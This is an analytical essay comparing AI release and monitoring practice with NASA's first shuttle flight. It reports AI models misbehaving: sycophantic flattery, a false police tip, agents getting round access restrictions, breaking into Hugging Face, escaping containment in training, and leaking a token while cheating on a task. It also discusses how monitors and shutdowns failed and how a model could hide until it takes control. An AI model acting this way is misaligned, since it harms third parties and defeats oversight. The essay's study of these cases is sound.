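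A bigger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well in a trial of any size.

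A longer trial might have helped if OpenAI had measured whether users stayed satisfied, since people who enjoy flattery at first may tire of it within a few days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The dates below come from OpenAI's longer account. The order in which users got the old version back is from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

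| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to roll out the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | They began to restore the earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

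Monitoring worked fairly well here. OpenAI noticed the fault within three days, reduced it within hours and removed it about two days later. The full rollback took around 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

But this fault was unusually easy to notice because ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and many of them saw the same change of tone at once. Restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT about deeply personal matters.

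OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy tests to its checks and said that staff could block a release on their own judgement, even if the numbers looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. These changes are sensible, and letting staff block a release might have stopped this update. They were a response to a fault that users could see and were willing to complain about.

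### Faults in logs that nobody had read

Nobody complained about the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there saying it might have information about a killing.

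Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police searched the site's records only after that, and found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them. If it had reached a detective, they could have spent weeks on it before hearing from Anthropic.

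Both organisations therefore had a record of the tip, but neither seems to have recognised its significance for most of the summer. The police had no reason to think an AI model had written to them. The model was working for its own developer, so no customer was watching it either, whereas ChatGPT's users had been able to compare the new version with the old one and complain to OpenAI.

Two days after calling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes several kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved and judged the practical effects minimal. It called most of the behaviour "persistence",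 because Claude had worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, and said it was changing the model's training.

OpenAI was slow to tell outsiders as well. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed any patient's records.

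A more serious incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for longer. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they thought Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. In that set they found a fourth break-in, from January.

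All four tests were supposed to run without an internet connection, but a wrong setting had left them connected. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read 481 million transcripts, so developers have to automate most of this work. Anthropic's first search was reasonable, but it missed a break-in that the company had recorded seven months earlier. Searching old logs can reveal what happened and whom to warn, but by then it may be too late to prevent the damage.

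### From an alert to a halt

Staff may also notice an effect long before they understand its cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal service the models had been misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the incident had affected its own data. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. By then its staff had been dealing with a related problem for 15 days,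 since before the main attack began.

In August OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to confirm that an alert was false, after which they would halt the process that had caused it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

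The next serious test of these arrangements came on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to be offline sent a question to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, it should have ended about two hours sooner.

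OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It added blocks at two independent layers of its network controls, so that one could fail without letting a model out. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run.

The company has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. The system works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, and the models also stop if the system itself goes down. 日本時事新聞 explains that most of the remaining delay comes from computers briefly relying on a saved copy of their permission to run, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

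This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. If the person who saw September's alert had tried to stop the run at once and such a halt had worked, the run would have lasted less than 20 minutes after the escape instead of nearly three hours. The same halt would have made almost no difference in July, when nobody at OpenAI knew for two weeks that there was anything to stop.

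Control Room also covers research, where a halt mainly inconveniences OpenAI's own staff. Stopping a public model would cut off everyone who relies on it, and staff would probably take longer to decide to do it. They could restore an earlier version instead, as they did with GPT-4o, but that took a day. A developer can rehearse a shutdown safely, which NASA could not do with its untried abort. The failure in September is a good reason to rehearse every week.

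It is uncertain how well monitoring will keep up with more capable models. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

### How much harm a delay causes

Suppose that a new model seriously harms someone once in every 100,000 conversations, people report 1 per cent of these harms, and the developer raises an alarm at the tenth report. On average, about 1,000 people will have been harmed by then. The number of users does not change this average, but the ten reports take longer to arrive when there are fewer users.

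The size of the release affects how many people are harmed after the alarm goes off. Suppose the developer needs four days to find the cause and withdraw the model. If the model handles 100 million conversations a day and harms 1,000 people a day, those four days add 4,000 harms. If it handles only 1 per cent of those conversations, they add 40, but the alarm comes after 100 days instead of one.

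In general, if *k* reports raise the alarm, people report a share *q* of the harms, each conversation causes harm with probability *h*, there are *N* conversations a day and the response takes *d* days, the expected number of harms is

*k* ÷ *q* + *h* × *N* × *d*.

Only the second part depends on the size of the release.

| Release | Time until the alarm | Harms before the alarm | Harms during the response | Total |
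|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, four-day response | 1 day | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% of conversations, four-day response | 100 days | 1,000 | 40 | 1,040 |
| Everyone, one-hour response | 1 day | 1,000 | About 42 | About 1,042 |
| Everyone, four-day response, 10% of harms reported | 2.4 hours | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| 1% of conversations, four-day response, 10% of harms reported | 10 days | 100 | 40 | 140 |

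A developer who could respond in an hour would do almost as well with a full release as a slower developer would with a 1 per cent stage. The strongest argument for relying on monitoring is that, for an ordinary fault that people report, a fast enough response can substitute for a smaller release. But responding within an hour is very hard. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop a single internal run after a person saw the alert, and about two days to remove an update it knew was bad.

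In this example, staging reduces harm only if the stage lasts until the alarm. A stage of 13 days, the length of OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, would produce about 130 harms and one report. The developer would probably see nothing alarming and go ahead with the full release. The remaining reports would arrive within a day, and another 4,000 harms would occur during the four-day response. The total would again be about 5,000, because the short stage would only have delayed most of the harm.

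Even a short stage is useful when a fault is more common. If the model harmed someone once in every 1,000 conversations, a full release would trigger the alarm after about 14 minutes, but the model would harm another 400,000 people during the four-day response. A 1 per cent stage would trigger the alarm after one day, and the model would harm another 4,000. The fault in the sycophantic update was also common and took days to remove. A small stage would have spared most of ChatGPT's users if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy.

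Unlike a smaller release, better reporting reduces the harm done before the alarm is raised. A developer could make reporting easier, search the logs for likely harms, or raise the alarm after fewer reports. If three reports were enough, the alarm would come after about 300 harms, though staff would have to investigate more false alarms. Staff also have to recognise that ten complaints concern the same fault, which is harder because people complain about chatbots all the time.

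The formula also shows why the police tip is worrying. When the people affected don't know that an AI model was involved, *q* is close to zero, and the expected number of harms before the alarm has no upper limit. A smaller release would slow the harm, but the developer would still have to find the fault in its own logs.

Neither method is suitable for a harm that must not happen even once. An alarm triggered by the first report comes after the first harm, and if people report only 1 per cent of cases, about 100 will have happened by then. Suppose that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in each conversation. At 100 million conversations a day, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe within 30 days. At 1 per cent of that scale the chance is 3 per cent, but a month without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the danger was absent. The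 developer would then widen access and still face nearly the whole risk. A small release gives the developer more time, but somebody has to use it to find the fault in another way.

### What nobody can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that if the model had been open source, "you can't roll these things back". A developer who has published a model's weights can release a better version, but some people will keep using the old one out of habit, and anyone who wants to use the fault to cause harm has good reason to keep it too.

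A developer who plans to publish weights can first offer the model as a hosted service, which would reveal many ordinary faults while a rollback was still possible. It would not show how people might misuse the weights, because the developer's filters and monitors protect only the hosted version. Others can remove safeguards from a downloaded copy or train it for a new purpose, as researchers did with GPT-2. Publishing the weights is therefore a new release with its own risks, even if the hosted model has behaved well for a year.

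Information is often just as hard to recall. TechSpot describes a case in which an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access token, which works like a password, in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. A company can cancel a token within minutes, but it can't undo what someone has already done with it. Nobody can take back a leaked medical record or instructions for making a weapon. If a model gave such instructions to one person in a preview of 50, the small size of the preview would do little to limit the harm.

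The most extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. The developer's tools for stopping the system no longer work, whereas other harms leave them intact. Control Room can stop a model that runs on OpenAI's computers, but it could not stop a copy running somewhere else. After the July break-in, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to 日本時事新聞. The models in that incident did not escape human control in this stronger sense, because people found out what they were doing and stopped them, though only after the models had reached another company's systems.

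### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI differs from almost everything engineers have built before because its failure could be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from failures, including fatal ones. NASA found out why Challenger and Columbia were lost, and resumed shuttle flights after each accident. If a superintelligent system killed everyone or took permanent control, nobody would be able to correct the design.

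Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to test their methods on weaker systems, but think the results will not carry over reliably. A weak system cannot take control whatever its goals are, so it has little reason to try, and behaving well may be the best way for it to achieve those goals. A much stronger system might be able to take control. Nobody can safely rehearse that situation, because a realistic rehearsal would give the system a real chance to succeed. The first critical try is the first time a system has this chance, and the developers' methods have to work then.

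If this is right, closely monitoring the first deployment cannot replace earlier proof of safety, because a record of the disaster would be useless. Staged access would not help much either, because it limits harms that grow with the number of users, and a system capable of taking control might need only one opportunity.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, gave the strongest reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers have to get the first critical try right, but argued that they can learn from earlier failures. If AI improves gradually, he argued, weaker systems will deceive people, evade restrictions and resist correction in cases where the damage is limited. Developers can then study these failures, try remedies and see which still work on the next system.

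The events of 2026 give this reply some support. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" and changed how it trained and contained its models. Its monitors had taken 11 days to raise an alert after the main attack began, but took 15 minutes in the September incident. The incidents were different enough that the comparison is rough, but the company had clearly learned something. It was able to learn from the July failure because the models involved were not capable enough to do lasting damage.

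The events of September also exposed a weakness in the reply. OpenAI had fixed its detection of escapes but not its means of stopping them, so the shutdown did not work during a second escape. If the model had been dangerous enough, 15 minutes' warning would have been useless. Earlier attempts are reassuring only if developers finish learning from one before they start the next, which is difficult when they release new models every few months.

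Yudkowsky and Soares also have a good answer to the claim that earlier failures will be informative. Developers can learn only from the failures they see. People eventually discovered the incidents of 2026 because the models had left traces. A more capable model might leave none, or might behave well until no one could stop it. The developers would then have a long record of apparent successes and would be most confident just before the critical try. Gradual progress does not rule this out, because a small increase in ability could make hiding worthwhile.

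The disagreement therefore depends on how closely the dangerous failure would resemble the harmless ones. NASA learned a great deal about landing the shuttle from the Enterprise glides, but nothing about how its thrusters would disturb the air at Mach 24. Christiano's reply is convincing for failures that appear early in a mild form, as many already have, but much less so for a model that deliberately waits to misbehave. Researchers can try to provoke that behavior in the laboratory, but they cannot be sure they have seen it.

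The first critical try might also come before any release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and the agent that got out in September was still in training. A system able to take control could do so during testing or training.

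## Who bears the risk and who decides

A dangerous test can harm people who never agreed to take part in it. John Young and Robert Crippen had agreed to fly Columbia, and few people knew the shuttle better. Many people who use a new AI model know very little about it, and a model can also harm people who have never used one.

### The crew and the people below

Young and Crippen trained for about three years. According to Crippen's oral history, they each practised around 1,500 landing approaches, many of them in New Mexico, in a business jet whose computer made it handle like the shuttle. They also helped shape the vehicle. Crippen and two other astronauts worked on the cockpit's 2,214 switches and displays, about three times as many as in Apollo's command module. Young told collectSPACE that more than 600 people in California had worked with Crippen on the software.

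Crippen also tried out some of the emergency plans. NASA wanted a way to repair missing tiles in orbit, so he practised crawling along the orbiter's underside in a simulator in Denver. He soon decided that he would tear off more tiles than he could replace, and that engineers would have to make sure the tiles stayed on.

Young and Crippen both knew the flight plan was cautious. NASA's *It's "GO" for Young, Crippen & Columbia*, a staff newsletter from March 1981, prints part of their press conference, in which Crippen said that a single significant failure would bring them home on the second day and a couple of failures would bring them home on the first. He thought they would probably come home early.

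Even so, Young and Crippen could not have known how dangerous the flight was. NASA later estimated their chance of dying at about 1 in 12, far higher than even its engineers had believed in 1981. When they agreed to fly a vehicle that nobody fully understood, they were not knowingly accepting that risk, because nobody had told them about it.

People under the flight path had no say. John Yardley refused to bring an empty orbiter across California, probably partly for their sake, though Young did not give Yardley's reason. People on the ground had stronger protection during the climb than during the glide home, when nobody could destroy the orbiter. If the shuttle headed towards a town during the climb, an Air Force officer could blow up the boosters and the tank, even with the crew aboard.

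### The accident on the launch pad

The preparations for STS-1 killed three people. On 19 March 1981, Young and Crippen rehearsed the countdown. Nitrogen normally filled the compartment around the main engines during a countdown, to stop hydrogen or oxygen from building up there. Engineers suspected a leak, so this time they kept the nitrogen flowing after the rehearsal ended.

NASA's *Tough Transitions* (2011), a case study of the accident, explains why safety reviewers at NASA and its contractor never saw the change. The written instructions listed the extra steps but not the extra time, and somebody had marked "no" in the box for an increased hazard. The change was one of more than 500 made to the rehearsal. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken one person two working weeks.

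The controllers knew the nitrogen was still flowing but not that technicians were about to enter the compartment, and the technicians did not know about the nitrogen. John Bjornstad went in first, followed by Forrest Cole and William Wolford. Nitrogen has no smell, and a few breaths without oxygen can make a person pass out without warning. Jimmy Harper and Nick Mullon came to help and passed out too. The emergency air packs were too far away to help.

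Bjornstad died on the day of the accident, and Cole died on 1 April. Mullon died in 1995 from the accident's lasting effects, according to NASA's *40 Years Ago*. Young and Crippen paid tribute to Bjornstad and Cole from orbit. The newsletter that covered the astronauts' press conference came out eight days after the accident. A short item in it described the countdown test as successful and did not mention the men.

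Investigators found many of the same failings as in the Apollo fire of 1967. After that fire, Congress had asked for timely reviews of test procedures, but Kennedy Space Center had still not complied by 1981.

The technicians had chosen a dangerous job, but nobody had told them about this danger. The organisations that Claude broke into during Anthropic's hacking tests knew even less, because they did not know there was a test.

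### Who is exposed to a new AI model

| People | What they usually know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | That the model is new, and perhaps how it did in tests | Report faults to the people who built it |
| Preview partners | That they have an early version | Report faults, negotiate terms or leave |
| Ordinary users | Often little more than the model's name | Complain or switch to another model |
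| Third parties | Often nothing | Complain or sue, if they find out |

Staff are the closest match to Young and Crippen, but an employee whose team has started using a new model may not feel free to refuse.

Preview partners are organisations, so whoever signs the agreement accepts some risk on behalf of other people. A bank that lets an early model work on its systems also exposes its customers to risk, and they may never hear about it.

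Users get some benefit in return for the risk, unlike the police in Philadelphia, who gained nothing from the model that sent them a false tip about a murder.

### What informed consent would require

In research ethics, people give informed consent when they understand the main risks, are free to refuse and can drop out later. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) argues that computing researchers should not intervene in people's lives without informed consent, unless the risk is minimal or the benefits outweigh the risk. It also recommends that conferences ask for proof of an ethics review whenever researchers try new technology on people. A company usually doesn't need such a review to release a product, even if it learns the same things from its users.

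Commercial spaceflight offers a model for consent to unknown dangers. In *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed requiring passengers to give informed consent. Under the final rules, a company must tell passengers in writing that some hazards are unknown and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and must give them a chance to ask questions.

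An AI developer could similarly tell users how long a model has been in use, what its known faults are, and how rare a fault would have to be for the tests to miss it. It could also let them keep the previous version for a while. This would be much closer to informed consent than a long contract that hardly anyone reads.

None of this would help third parties, because nobody can ask everyone a model might affect for consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) discusses what researchers can do in this situation. They can seek consent from a group, give public notice or ask an independent ethics board to waive the requirement. Public notice is easy for a developer, but it gives people no way to refuse. A government can speak for the public as a group, though some people will disagree with its decision.

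Individual consent may also not be enough. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) re-examines a discontinued experiment in which researchers secretly used AI agents to persuade members of an online forum. Some agents claimed a profession or a traumatic past. Members objected that nobody had asked them and that the forum banned undisclosed automation. The paper points out that such agents may harm a whole community and its shared rules. A member who agrees to argue with a machine cannot consent for everyone else in the discussion.

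In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argued that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, because people cannot foresee all its effects before it is in use. He adapted rules from medical research to judge such experiments. For example, there should be no other reasonable way to learn the same things, the scale should grow deliberately, and people should know about the experiment and be able to withdraw.

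A staged release with a working rollback would meet some of these conditions. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did badly on them. OpenAI did not ask users whether they wanted the update, and released it to all users within two days.

### The comparison with ordinary products

Someone could reply that every new product is an experiment in this sense. Carmakers and software companies also sell products with faults they have missed, and their customers don't sign consent forms. Instead, companies must disclose known dangers, customers can buy something else, and injured people can sue.

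Strict consent rules could also discourage monitoring if a developer needed consent to study how people use a model, but not to release it without monitoring it.

This reply is convincing for ordinary faults that affect the user. The person who lost spreadsheet data to a bad macro could have kept a backup or used another program. The reply is much weaker for third parties, who did not choose the product and may never see a warning about it. They can sue only if they find out a model was involved and can prove it caused the harm.

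Liability also works badly when the damage could exceed what the developer is worth. Suppose that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and that the developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer more than the expected loss it avoided.

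Whether a release is more like a product or an experiment depends partly on why the developer wants people to use it. A developer with good evidence that a model is safe can fairly call it a product, but one that needs public use to find out whether the model is dangerous should accept some of a researcher's duties. It is harder to claim that users are just customers when there is a strong argument that only real use can reveal serious faults.

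Calling something a product can also change who is exposed to it. The Space Review's *STS-5 and the impact of Apollo-era decision-making*, a critical essay, describes how NASA wanted to fly four astronauts on the shuttle's fifth flight but had only two ejection seats. NASA chose to do without ejection seats rather than add two more. The essay argues that it then had to call the shuttle operational and stop calling its crews test pilots. The danger had hardly changed, but by January 1986 Challenger was carrying a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe.

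### Whether the crew should have a veto

Young had more influence over the test plan than any user has over an AI release. Managers had good reason to listen when he objected to practising the return to the launch site, because he was experienced and his own life was at risk.

People who will be aboard also have a strong reason to look for problems. Crippen told collectSPACE that the work means more to astronauts who know they will fly the vehicle themselves. He advised the crews of new capsules to get to know the builders and make sure engineers tested everything they could on the ground.

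Young and Crippen badly wanted to fly. In *Space Shuttle's 1st Pilot*, Crippen says the first flight of any vehicle is especially appealing to a test pilot. Such eagerness makes an astronaut's objection better evidence about a plan's safety than approval would be. Suppose one test plan in five is too dangerous, and an eager astronaut objects to 40 per cent of the dangerous plans and 2 per cent of the sound ones. An objection would raise the chance that a plan is too dangerous from 20 per cent to 83 per cent, while approval would lower it only to 13 per cent.

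Managers therefore had more reason to trust Young when he argued against the abort test than when he argued for a crew on the first flight.

A right to refuse is also much weaker than a veto over the flight, because NASA could ask somebody else. The astronaut office had 20-odd people who wanted to go first. Suppose 20 of them considered a plan so dangerous that each had a 90 per cent chance of refusing. If they decided independently, NASA would still have had about a 61 per cent chance of finding two who would go.

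A veto for the crew would have stopped NASA from replacing them with more willing volunteers. But it would not have protected people in California if the crew was willing to fly. It would also have given later crews no say, even though they might have benefited from a test that the first crew refused to do. The crew should have been able to stop the flight, but not to approve it alone.

### How NASA later divided the decision

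NASA eventually wrote the same view into its safety policy (NASA, 2008), which required several people to agree before anyone took a remaining risk. An independent technical expert had to support the decision, a safety official had to find the risk acceptable, and the manager had to accept it formally. The people taking the risk had to volunteer, and one of their supervisors also had to consent because, in the policy's words, a volunteer "might be reluctant to decline". NASA's administrator could consent on behalf of the public.

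The independent experts were a response to the loss of Columbia. The accident board recommended an independent engineering authority, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* quotes the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which replaced the earlier policy, no longer explicitly requires risk takers to volunteer. Employees can refuse work if they find its risk of death or serious injury unacceptable, and officials consent to risk on behalf of the public and the workforce. Independent experts still state whether they agree with a decision. If they disagree, the decision goes to a manager one level up, but the experts cannot forbid a flight by themselves. One named person, not a committee, is accountable for accepting each risk.

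These rules would have suited STS-1 better than a crew veto or a decision by programme managers alone. But independent reviewers can judge only the information they receive. The safety reviewers never saw the nitrogen change because of one wrongly marked box. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. The presidential commission on the accident found that the people who made the final decision had not known about this advice.

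AI developers face the same problem when they decide which changes need a full review. If the team that wants to release an update can also label it minor, the team can avoid the review without breaking any rule.

### Who can stop an AI release

Company leaders have the most direct power over a release. Anthropic used that power in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. But leaders also have the most to gain from releasing a model, and they can change their own rules.

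Safety staff usually advise a company's leaders. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and afterwards said that staff could block a release on their own judgement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has used this power, because a release that staff stop early may never become public. In 2026 OpenAI paused its own trial of a long-running model after seeing it get round restrictions. The pause limited internal use rather than a public release, and it is unclear whether safety staff could have ordered it themselves.

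A company's board can overrule its leaders. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. A veto used in secret may still make managers more careful, but it gives the public little reason to trust them.

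Governments have publicly limited releases. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 19 days under a US government order, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at officials' request. Roytburg and Nolan point out that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, while Anthropic disputed its order but had to comply.

Officials are better placed than developers to protect third parties because they do not profit from a release the way developers do. But in these cases they were mainly worried about hackers and hostile states. They might be much less concerned about, for example, a model that misleads lonely users.

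They also had no settled rules. On its first day in office, the Trump administration had dropped a requirement that developers give the government their safety test results. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the new approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said it had "no consistent rules". Critics warned that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

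These are good objections to how the government used its power, but they don't justify leaving the decision to developers. NASA's later rules state who must agree, who speaks for the public and what happens when an expert objects. A government could write similar rules for AI, including a deadline for officials to respond and a way for developers to appeal.
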